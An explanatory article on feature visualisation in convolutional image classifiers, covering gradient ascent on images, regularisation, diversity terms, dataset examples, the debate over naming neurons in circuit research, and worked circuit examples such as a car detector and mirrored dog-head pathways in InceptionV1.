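# Feature visualisation and the naming of neurons in circuit analysis

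## How feature visualisation makes a picture of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates one chosen part of an artificial neural network, usually a single neuron, so that a person can see what sort of input that part responds to. Researchers developed the technique, which many papers call activation maximisation, on image classifiers between 2009 and 2017. Since then, researchers who trace how a network computes its answers have used the images to name neurons, and other researchers have questioned whether the images are good enough for that purpose.

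Researchers need to name neurons because the numbers in a trained network have no labels. Anyone who has the network can read every number stored in it and record every intermediate result while it processes a photograph. A researcher may know that unit 409 of some layer gave a high output on a photograph, and that it feeds unit 12 of the next layer with a negative weight, but not know what either unit is for.

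### The parts of a network

The researchers who use these images to name neurons did most of their early work on InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its design. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It has 22 layers with adjustable parameters, and the paper's counts for each layer add up to about 6.8 million parameters.

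Nearly all of those numbers are weights. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) depicts the activations of one layer as a cube, in which two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel, a detector that the network runs at every position. The layer mixed4b has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, which makes 100,352 activations per image. All 196 copies of a channel detect the same thing in different places,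 so circuit researchers usually treat the channel as one neuron. They label it by its layer and an arbitrary index, so 4b:409 is channel 409 of mixed4b.

The terms feature, direction and circuit come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the programme of circuit research. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a number, such as how strongly a curve of one orientation is present at some spot. *Zoom In* proposes that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

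The labelling problem does not arise in the first layer, because its weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. A researcher can print those weights as a small image and see an edge or a contrast of colours. From the second layer on, the weights connect to other unlabelled neurons, and printing them gives nothing that a person can recognise. Feature visualisation relates these later neurons to pixels in a different way.

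### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the question into an optimisation problem. Write x for the image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen neuron. The weights stay frozen, and a program searches for the x that makes a(x) as large as possible:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record a(x).
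3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising or the steps run out.

Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. One backward pass through InceptionV1 gives the rate for each of the image's 150,528 colour values.

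A neuron with two inputs illustrates the loop. If its weights are w = (3, 4) and we leave out the step that replaces negative totals with zero, its activation is a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. This has no maximum, because doubling the brightness of the input doubles the activation, so we rescale x to length 1 after every step. At the starting point (1, 0), the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Adding a tenth of it to x gives (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to (0.956, 0.294), where the activation is 4.04. The next step raises the activation to 4.56, and further steps converge on (0.6, 0.8), where it is 5.

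That end point is the weight vector divided by its own length, w/‖w‖. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, give this formula for any neuron in the first hidden layer and remark that the nonlinearity makes such a formula hard to find for higher layers. In the first layer, feature visualisation therefore only reproduces the picture a researcher gets by printing the weights. It becomes useful in the deeper layers, where the same search still runs but no formula predicts the result.

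Erhan and colleagues used much the same method as in the example. They started from pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and after each step they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in their dataset. They also maximised the neuron's total input before the nonlinearity, which helps in a network like InceptionV1. If the total is negative for the starting noise, the neuron outputs zero and small changes to the image leave it at zero, so a program that followed only the gradient of the output would never change the noise.

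The quantity a(x) need not be the activation of one neuron at one position. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which gave the method its standard form, mostly maximised a whole channel over all positions at once. In early layers this produces a repeating pattern like wallpaper, because each copy of the detector covers only a small patch of the image. A researcher can also maximise a weighted sum of neurons, which gives a picture of a direction, or the score of an output class. For classes, Olah and his colleagues preferred the raw score to the final probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, and an image that does this need not look like the class.

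### Why the bare method gives noise

The loop above fails on a modern classifier. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show that it produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness flips from one pixel to the next, and that the chosen neuron still responds strongly to it. Tuning the step size does not fix this. If the program runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects in ordinary photographs also appears, but the noise dominates.

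Part of the reason is the freedom of the search. With 150,528 values to adjust, many changes that are individually too small to notice can add up to a large change in activation, and nothing in the objective favours images that resemble photographs. Adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets them wrong, exploit the same freedom. The design of the network also contributes. Several layers of InceptionV1 move across the image two positions at a time or pass on only the largest value in a small neighbourhood. In the backward pass, these operations give some pixels a larger share of the gradient than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and every step strengthens that pattern in the image. The three authors think this effect matters a good deal but say that they do not fully understand how the patterns form.

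The remedies go by the name of regularisation. In its simplest form the program maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural and λ sets its strength. One common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1 with the same number of bright pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi brought this penalty into the field in 2015. Other researchers blurred the image slightly at each step, which has the effect of a penalty that rises with frequency. Both methods also suppress real edges, which consist of high frequencies as much as noise does.

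Random movement avoids some of that damage. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount and computes the gradient for the moved copy. A checkerboard that activates the neuron only in one exact alignment loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, while an eye or a snout still activates it. Over many steps, the search therefore favours patterns that activate the neuron on average across small movements. Even slight movements worked very well in trials by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, especially when combined with some general control of high frequencies.

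Their own control was to have the program adjust the strengths of waves instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the whole frame to fluctuations from pixel to pixel, and the Fourier transform converts between pixel values and wave strengths. In photographs the slow waves carry most of the energy. The researchers used a scale that gives every frequency equal energy, so a step of a given size alters broad shapes more than fine grain. They treated colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

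Such a change of coordinates leaves the peaks of a(x) where they were, but alters how fast the program moves in each direction and thus which peak a run is likely to reach. The paper leaves open whether it also acts as a regulariser. With ordinary ascent, the image kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that ordinary ascent is only very slow. But with every other regulariser turned off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

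These interventions were light for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. At each of 2,560 steps, the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

A learned prior constrains the image much more heavily. A second network, trained on photographs, generates the image, and the program searches only among the images this generator can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture activate the neuron and which parts merely come from the generator. If a dog's ear appears beside a dog's eye, the neuron may respond to both, or the generator may never produce an eye without an ear. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to name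 the neuron, and a slightly unrealistic picture from a weaker regulariser is often safer.

### One run, one pattern

Even a clear picture can leave out half of what a neuron responds to. For example, the activation of the two-input neuron above could instead be the larger of two responses, 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 4x₁ − 3x₂. A deep neuron can behave roughly like this if two earlier neurons that detect different things both excite it. With the length of x fixed at 1, the activation has two peaks of 5, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

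The run that starts at (1, 0) now ends at a different point. At (1, 0), the first response is 3 and the second is 4, so the gradient follows the second and the run climbs to (0.8, −0.6). A run that starts at (0, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.8). Each run produces a perfect picture of one pattern, with no sign of the other.

Erhan and colleagues foresaw that there could be several peaks and suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. In the example, the average, brought back to length 1, gives an activation of only 3.54 and resembles neither pattern. Keeping only the highest can discard a pattern that the neuron does respond to. If the second response were weaker, say 3.2x₁ − 2.4x₂, a run from (1, 0) would still climb to its peak, but the activation there would be 4, and the researcher would discard that picture for the one with an activation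 of 5. Displaying all the results is the sound choice, provided that the random starts reach every peak.

The diversity term removes some of that dependence on luck. The program optimises several images together and subtracts a penalty for their similarity. For two images of the small neuron, the score is the sum of their activations minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images at right angles. Two images on the same peak score 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, while a pair with one image on each peak shows both patterns and scores 10. The score is highest, at about 10.19, when each image is some 11 degrees past its peak, away from the other, so the term adds variety but also distorts the images slightly.

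For real networks Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured similarity with an idea from artistic style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the style of another. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer they multiplied the two activations at every position and added up the products:

G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p.

The table G records which channels are active together but not where in the image, so it captures texture and style more than layout. The diversity term is the negative sum, over all pairs of images, of the cosine similarity between their tables. "Feature Visualization" reports that its authors had a limited understanding of the different forms of this term.

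The diversity term can greatly change how a viewer interprets a neuron. An ordinary run on 4a:143 gave a picture with eyes and downward curves, from which a viewer might conclude that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them showed fur. Photographs that activate the neuron broadly supported the fur interpretation, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For 5a:9, which responds to balls, the term produced several kinds of ball, although it did not separate footballs from golf or tennis balls as neatly as a person would. As in the small example, the term can also distort the results, because making the pictures differ can add unrelated details such as stray eyes. The varied pictures for 4e:55 contained cats, foxes and cars, so it is a polysemantic neuron,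 one that responds to several unrelated features.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) searched the dataset for varied images that activate the neuron. They started the optimisation from these images instead of from noise, so that each run would begin near a different peak in the neuron's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that this had limited success.

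### Real photographs, and the case of 4b:409

A simpler way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. Researchers call these photographs dataset examples. The method needs no optimiser or regulariser, and the images are already natural. Its weakness is that things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs, so the examples may not show which of them the neuron responds to.

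The photographs that most activate neuron 4b:409 show dogs' heads. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah asks how anyone could know from these photographs that the neuron detects dog heads. It might instead detect snouts, with a receptive field (the region of the image that can affect it) large enough to include the rest of the head. Or it might detect a texture of fur that dogs have only on their heads. Much the same photographs would activate the neuron most in all three cases, because nearly every picture of a dog's head contains a snout and that fur.

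Feature visualisation distinguishes a dog-head detector from a snout or fur detector because it starts from noise and adds only what raises the activation. For a snout detector, it should produce snouts without eyes above them, and for a fur detector, it should fill the frame with fur. The picture for 4b:409 combines snout, eyes and fur in one arrangement, and Olah concludes that the neuron detects something close to a dog's head.

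This argument is stronger than one based on the photographs alone, but it depends on someone recognising a head in the picture. It also requires the regulariser to contain no information about dogs. Random shifts and wave coordinates meet this requirement because they favour no object over another, but a generator trained on photographs of animals would not. A picture of one peak in the neuron's response also doesn't rule out another peak elsewhere.

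Photographs have the advantage on that last point. So Olah and colleagues use the generated picture to establish a causal link between a pattern and the neuron, and dataset examples to test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus also activates it. Photographs can also cover the whole range of activations, including the weak and moderate responses that a search for the maximum misses. The two neurons from this section show why a careful researcher uses both methods. For 4b:409, the photographs left the question open and the generated picture helped to settle it. For 4a:143, a single generated picture suggested a head, and more varied pictures, along with a photograph of a spoon, corrected the mistake.

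### From 2009 to 2017, and later models

Erhan and colleagues also saw problems with dataset examples. A researcher has to decide how many to keep and then work out what they have in common, and often only part of each image accounts for the activation. Their alternative worked surprisingly well on small images. They tried it on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12, using networks with three hidden layers trained without labels. They started from nine random points for each neuron, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. When they also tested each finished pattern on the other neurons, it mostly activated the one they had made it for. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged to a single pattern. The group suspected that the greater complexity of the images was the cause, and doubted that the method would produce a simple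 picture of a deep neuron on larger ones.

Researchers tested that doubt on convolutional networks for full-sized photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that it needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about a neuron's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the neuron's response the same. They preferred to show which patterns in the training images activate a neuron. Their objection about invariances was fair, and the later work on diversity answers it only in part.

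After that, progress came largely from new regularisers. In 2015, researchers introduced total variation, blurring and random shifts. Mordvintsev and his colleagues at Google attracted wide attention with DeepDream, which applies the method to an entire layer and fills ordinary photographs with eyes and animals. Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several new regularisers to get more recognisable images and released the code as an open-source tool. Learned generators followed in 2016. *Feature Visualization* then showed that fairly light methods were enough to produce high-quality pictures, and provided one for every channel of InceptionV1 from layer 3a to layer 5b. The circuit researchers later used these pictures to name neurons.

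The method needs only a network through which a program can compute gradients, so it is not limited to InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues show matching curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, all convolutional classifiers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply a version with wave coordinates and random movements to three more convolutional networks and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has no convolutional channels, so they took one component of the internal vector that the network keeps for each patch, combined its values across all patches and maximised the result. For output classes such as ladybird and pineapple, all four networks gave pictures with the right colours and motifs, but the transformer's were more diffuse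 and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the transformer combining information from the whole image at once, whereas a convolutional network uses local filters.

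## The argument that neurons need names, as variables in a program do

A picture of what activates a neuron gives information only about that neuron. Circuit researchers also wanted to use these pictures to read the weights. In the 2020 talk that used 4b:409 as an example, Olah shows a list of eight variables, including is_line, is_wheel, is_dog_neck_head_right and is_car, each followed by an equals sign and three question marks. The weights contain what belongs in place of the question marks, because they determine how each neuron's activation follows from earlier ones. But a researcher can't use a weight to fill in the question marks without knowing which variables it connects. Olah therefore puts understanding the neurons correctly before understanding the weights between them.

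A small made-up case shows why the order matters. Suppose that unit 12 of some layer computes

v₁₂ = max(0, 0.8v₃ + 0.6v₇ − 0.5v₉).

Anyone can do this arithmetic without learning what the unit is for. If v₃ stands for a snout, v₇ for fur and v₉ for a wheel, the same line describes a unit that adds up evidence for an animal's head and counts a wheel against it. The numbers 3, 7 and 9 are arbitrary, since a programmer could swap units 3 and 7, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. Even the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. If the programmer doubles unit 3's incoming weights and its constant, and halves its outgoing weights, the 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the network's output stays the same.

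*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which consists of processor instructions and usually lacks the original variable names. To understand such a program, someone has to work out what each register (a small store inside the processor) holds and name it to keep track of it. The weights correspond to the instructions and the neurons roughly to the registers. Feature visualisations are "automatic variable names", because a computer can produce them before anyone has studied the neuron. The article adds that neuroscientists who map the connections between brain cells would very much like to know whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Researchers on artificial networks already have those values, yet had rarely looked at them beyond the first layer.

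### The argument step by step

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, turns the comparison into an argument. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks. The parameters correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or direction to a single variable. The essay is informal, but its reasoning amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

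1. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to survey its behaviour on all of them.
2. The parameters are a finite description of that behaviour.
3. Nobody can understand a parameter without understanding the activations it connects.
4. The activations of a layer, taken together, also have too many possible values to survey.
5. Researchers must therefore split the activations into parts that they can understand separately.

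If each colour value of an InceptionV1 image can take 256 levels, there are about 10^362,500 possible images. Nearly all of them are noise, but Olah, who was once quite invested in considering only realistic images, argues that these also vary in a great many ways, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem of too many inputs by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by explaining a network's behaviour only near one image, but neither gives a general account of a large network. Not everyone needs such an account. A few thousand random photographs are enough to estimate how often a classifier errs on photographs of that sort, without understanding any neuron. The number of possible inputs matters to people who want to know what a network will do on inputs unlike their sample.

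The parameters are also finite, but the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them, and a description that long can be useless to a reader. Olah replies that compiled operating systems are also very large, and that people can often understand them eventually. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) are less hopeful. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they observe that researchers already have the exact computation and do not regard that as understanding. They also cite the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped its entire nervous system, but the map has not been enough to understand it. The worm is a weaker precedent than it looks because, as Voss and colleagues say of such maps in general, they show which cells connect but not the sign or strength of the connections.

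A more serious difficulty is that nobody reads all of a network's parameters. The full set covers every edge case, but the part a person reads may not. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a readable account loses the long tail of edge cases, and that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations no simple rule covers. Voss and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own work, since they generally look at a neuron's largest weights and don't know how much the long tail of small ones would add to the explanation.

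Olah illustrates how parameters depend on variables with the statement y = x + 5, which means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y are. He adds that the meaning of x and y ultimately comes from how the program uses them. This looks circular, since the weights make sense only through the neurons and the neurons only through the weights. Known meanings at both ends of the network break the circle, because the inputs are pixel colours and the outputs are classes that people have labelled. Feature visualisation works from the input end, so the name it provides covers what activates the neuron but not what later layers do with the activation.

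Hidden variables are sometimes unnecessary. If a network only multiplied and added, a researcher could multiply the weights of successive layers to get a single table that connects inputs directly to outputs. Olah mentions attention-only transformers, a simplified language model, as a case where something like this works. In most networks it fails, because neurons replace negative totals with zero. For example, if two hidden neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and an output adds them, the output is the absolute value of x. Multiplying the weights through gives 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that the output does not depend on x. Voss and colleagues report the same kind of cancellation in a neuron of InceptionV1 that detects boundaries between objects. To understand what such a neuron does, a researcher needs to know what the hidden neurons in between stand for.

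### Whether the parts exist

The argument shows that to reverse engineer a network, researchers must split its activations into parts they can understand one at a time. It doesn't show that the activations have such parts. Someone who doubts that they do can accept every premise and conclude that reverse engineering will fail.

Olah again draws on computers, this time as a reason for optimism. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent a single thing, partly because processors have operations that act on whole bytes. In a neural network, the operation that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each neuron separately, so it treats neurons differently from arbitrary mixtures of them. He calls this a privileged basis and expects it to encourage features to line up with neurons. This is only a tendency, and he acknowledges that many neurons are polysemantic, which makes the work much harder.

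How often the tendency prevails is an empirical question. In the 2020 talk Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, mostly in InceptionV1, with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers. That is too many to dismiss as luck, but it leaves most of the neurons without a reliable account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that neurons and other obvious components often fail to match meaningful roles, and that unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may guide the search for better ones. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers inspected 50 random neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Learned directions did better, so a network could still have meaningful parts even if its neurons are not those parts. In *A Mathematical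 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the field cannot succeed unless it is true. It seems right to treat the assumption as a conjecture, because researchers can collect evidence for it but the comparison with computer programs doesn't prove it.

A network might also have parts that people cannot name. Olah finds features surprisingly hard to define. The easy definition is a meaningful property of the input that someone can put into words, but he dislikes it because it excludes features that humans do not understand. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation divides, or perhaps as the things to which a network would ideally devote a neuron if it had enough neurons. He rejects the looser definition that counts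 any function of the input as a feature, because a "car and cat detector" would then count as much as a car detector. His preferred definitions make the argument more general but weaken its connection to names, because only the easy definition guarantees that a person could say what the variable stands for.

### What researchers use a name for

The argument so far concerns variables rather than their names. A patient reader could in principle follow a program whose variables were all numbered, as long as each held one coherent thing. The case for names is practical, and names have several uses with different requirements.

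At a minimum, names help people remember neurons. People struggle to remember hundreds of index numbers, and Olah prefers a small picture to "4b:409" because it is easier to remember and more informative. A name used only as a memory aid has to be distinctive, but it doesn't have to describe the neuron. The name "Great Bear", for example, helps people find seven stars that have nothing to do with bears.

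To read a weight, we need the neuron's name to be accurate as well as memorable. If v₃ in the example above responds to any dark rounded shape and not to snouts in particular, the account of unit 12 is wrong. The name also has to fit the neuron over the range of activations that matters to the next layer, which a picture made by maximising the activation does not guarantee.

Names also help researchers form hypotheses. Someone who thinks unit 12 detects animal heads will look for an earlier neuron that responds to ears and expect unit 12 to excite later neurons that respond to whole animals. A mistaken name can be productive, as long as somebody looks for the ear neuron and drops the name if it is missing.

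Finally, a team needs names so that it can share its findings. The circuit researchers sorted the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, such as curve detectors, partly to make it easier to talk to one another. They suspected that some of the families were real and regarded many others as categories of convenience. A name used for communication has to mean the same thing to everyone who uses it, so it matters a good deal whether the name is a picture or a word.

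### Pictures and words

Voss and colleagues use pictures because a program can make them automatically and because a single image often conveys a lot about the neuron. Using a picture also assumes less about what the neuron detects than using a word does. If someone had named 4a:143 a dog-head detector based on its first picture, the name would have been wrong, even though the picture accurately showed one pattern that activated the neuron.

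This caution has a drawback, because a researcher who offers a picture and claims little about it is hard to refute. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, stresses that the pictures require human interpretation. They look unnatural and ambiguous, and he thinks these are ideal conditions for people to see what they hope to see. A researcher who uses a picture to explain a weight is interpreting the picture, whether or not anyone writes the interpretation down. Two colleagues can agree that a diagram makes sense while one sees a head and the other sees fur. If one of them writes "dog head", the other can object or look for a counterexample, such as a photograph of a spoon that activates the neuron.

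Words also let a researcher search a list of ten thousand neurons for "wheel" and build new terms from old ones, as English combines "house" and "boat" into "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues value this ability to combine words, and add that successful words are specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse. But they distrust familiar words, such as the name "sentiment neuron" for a single unit in a language model whose activation matched human ratings of positive and negative text reasonably well. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

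Circuit researchers have coined words in much the same spirit. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Olah describes them as mysterious at first but meaningful on further study. English had no noun for what they detect, so the researchers called them high-low frequency detectors. The name is clumsy, but it has few misleading associations and describes a condition that an experimenter can check. An index number can't mislead anyone because it doesn't describe what a neuron detects, but for the same reason it doesn't help a researcher interpret a weight. It makes sense to keep the index to identify the neuron, the picture as evidence, and a name or phrase to express what the researcher believes the neuron detects.

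### Wishful mnemonics

The main objection to naming neurons is older than feature visualisation. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which criticised his own field for, among other habits, giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called these names wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage, in which McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and is the person most likely to be misled. His remedy was to rename the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it implements some part of understanding. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a short appreciation of the paper, describes the fault as naming things after what the programmer would like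 them to do, and notes that McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

The objection applies with some force to circuits. Suppose researchers name one neuron "snout", another "fur" and a third "dog head", and then find that the first two excite the third. Because snouts and fur ought to support dog heads, the names make the finding look natural, and the finding then seems to confirm the names. But if the first neuron really detects dark round shapes and the second a kind of texture, the weights are the same and the explanation is false. With thousands of neurons and millions of weights, someone who selects the connections that make sense will find plenty. Using pictures does not solve the problem, since a picture of a snout is at least as suggestive as the word.

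*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* makes a similar complaint about technical terms in general. The 2018 paper uses "suggestive definitions" for terms whose everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has argued for, such as "thought vectors". It accepts such language where writers qualify it properly. Mitchell rejects the defence that everyone knows the terms are only shorthand, because shorthand can mislead the public and shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing.

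McDermott's programmer chose the name "UNDERSTAND" to express a hope about the code. By contrast, a fixed procedure produces a feature visualisation from the trained network, and the person running it may have no expectation of what will appear. Hope can influence the naming only afterwards, when someone decides what the picture shows and which neurons to write about. Circuit researchers also start with the kind of symbols McDermott wanted his colleagues to end up with, such as 4b:409, which suggest nothing. They eventually need names, because a circuit written entirely in such symbols is just an uninterpreted list of weights. But they can check their names by removing them from the diagram and asking what evidence remains that unit 3 responds to snouts and to little else.

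The circuit researchers anticipated part of the objection. They say that a picture works like a variable name, replacing an arbitrary number with a more meaningful symbol, and that they do not intend it to capture all of a neuron's behaviour. They also say that they studied some neurons in great detail and others for only a few minutes. On this view, a name is a working hypothesis that a researcher may use until it fails. The reply is fair, but it depends on readers remembering it. A circuit diagram uses the same sort of small picture for a neuron that someone examined for months and one that someone glanced at, and does not show how much evidence there is for either.

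A working hypothesis also needs some result that would count against it. By Freiesleben's demanding standard, a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Feature visualisation addresses at most the first condition. Freiesleben also cites earlier work in which removing apparently meaningful neurons had little or no effect on performance. That evidence is a problem for anyone who relies on the pictures alone, although a network with several neurons for the same feature could also lose one without much harm. Freiesleben says he would be persuaded by a network in which single neurons met both conditions. Olah reports one result of this kind, in which InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right when it lacked the neuron for right-facing heads and necks.

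## Case studies of circuits read from the weights between named neurons

The made-up unit 12 had one weight for each input. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights usually connects two neurons, with one weight for each relative position. With a 5 by 5 grid, the later neuron takes the earlier neuron's activation at 25 places around its position and multiplies each by a separate weight. The grid therefore shows the relative positions at which the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one, and how strongly.

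*Visualizing Weights* describes how circuit researchers read these grids:

1. Choose the neuron to explain.
2. Rank the neurons of the previous layer by the size of their weights to it. For a grid, a usual measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
3. Put the picture of each high-ranking neuron beside its grid.
4. Read the grid position by position, to see where the pictured pattern excites the chosen neuron and where it inhibits it.

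A neuron that takes input from all 512 channels of mixed4b through 5 by 5 grids has 12,800 weights, so ranking is unavoidable. A published diagram usually shows a handful of grids.

### A car from windows and wheels

An invented example shows what the names contribute. Unit 88 has a constant of −0.4 and receives input from units 17 and 42 through these 3 by 3 grids:

| Row of the grid | Weights from unit 17 | Weights from unit 42 |
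|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | −0.4, −0.2, −0.4 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | −0.3, −0.4, −0.3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 |

A reader can describe the calculation using only the units' index numbers. Unit 17 excites unit 88 from the top row and inhibits it from the bottom row, while unit 42 inhibits it from the top and excites it from the bottom, mostly from the two corners. This description is correct, but it doesn't show what kind of photograph activates unit 88.

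Now suppose that feature visualisation shows car windows for unit 17 and wheels for unit 42. The grids then describe a row of windows above a pair of wheels, which is a car seen from the side. For an upright car, let the window neuron have an activation of 1 at the three top positions and the wheel neuron an activation of 1 in the two bottom corners, with zero everywhere else. Unit 88 computes

(0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4) + (0.7 + 0.7) − 0.4 = 2.4.

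If someone turns the photograph upside down, the windows lie along the bottom and the wheels in the top corners, and the total is

(−0.3 − 0.4 − 0.3) + (−0.4 − 0.4) − 0.4 = −2.2,

so the neuron outputs zero. This assumes that the window neuron responds to an inverted window as strongly as to an upright one. A wheel looks much the same either way up, but a car window does not, so a careful researcher would check.

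The negative weights also matter for images without a car. An office wall with windows at all nine positions gives 1.4 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 0. Without the negative weights in the bottom row, the wall would give 1.0, and unit 88 would respond to buildings.

Olah and colleagues found a car-detecting neuron, 4c:447, in mixed4c. Windows excite it from the top of its grid and wheels from the bottom. Their diagram links it to three neurons in the previous layer, 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes these three inputs as windows, wheels and car bodies. In the layer after mixed4c, the car feature no longer has its own neuron and is spread over neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

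Voss and colleagues used a second method to interpret the same kind of car neuron, without choosing particular inputs. At each position of the grid, they treated the weights from all the input neurons as a direction in the earlier layer and made a picture of that direction. The pictures broadly showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. Agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the three inputs were picked only because they suited the explanation. The second method works badly where one position responds to several very different things, since a single picture cannot show them all.

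### Dog heads that face left and right

A longer circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads across four layers. For three layers it has two mirrored pathways, one with neurons for heads facing left and the other with neurons for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then merge in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement "unioning over cases".

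A simplified version fits in three lines. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

head = left + right

The result is 1 when exactly one of l and r is 1. If both are 1, the pathways cancel each other and the result is 0. This is an exclusive or. The real inhibition is less complete, and the essay claims only that the circuit has some properties of an exclusive or.

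The grids add detail to the list of connections. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head together with a neck, and the head excites each of them only if it is on the correct side for its orientation. At the merging step, the regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions for the two orientations, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs converge on the same point. The network could have recognised dogs by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced separate pathways.

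In the removal experiment from Olah's talk, the network misclassified right-facing animals, as one would expect if the left-facing pathway could not compensate. But the later head detectors also receive information about parts of the head through more direct connections, outside the two pathways.

### Detecting the absence of colour

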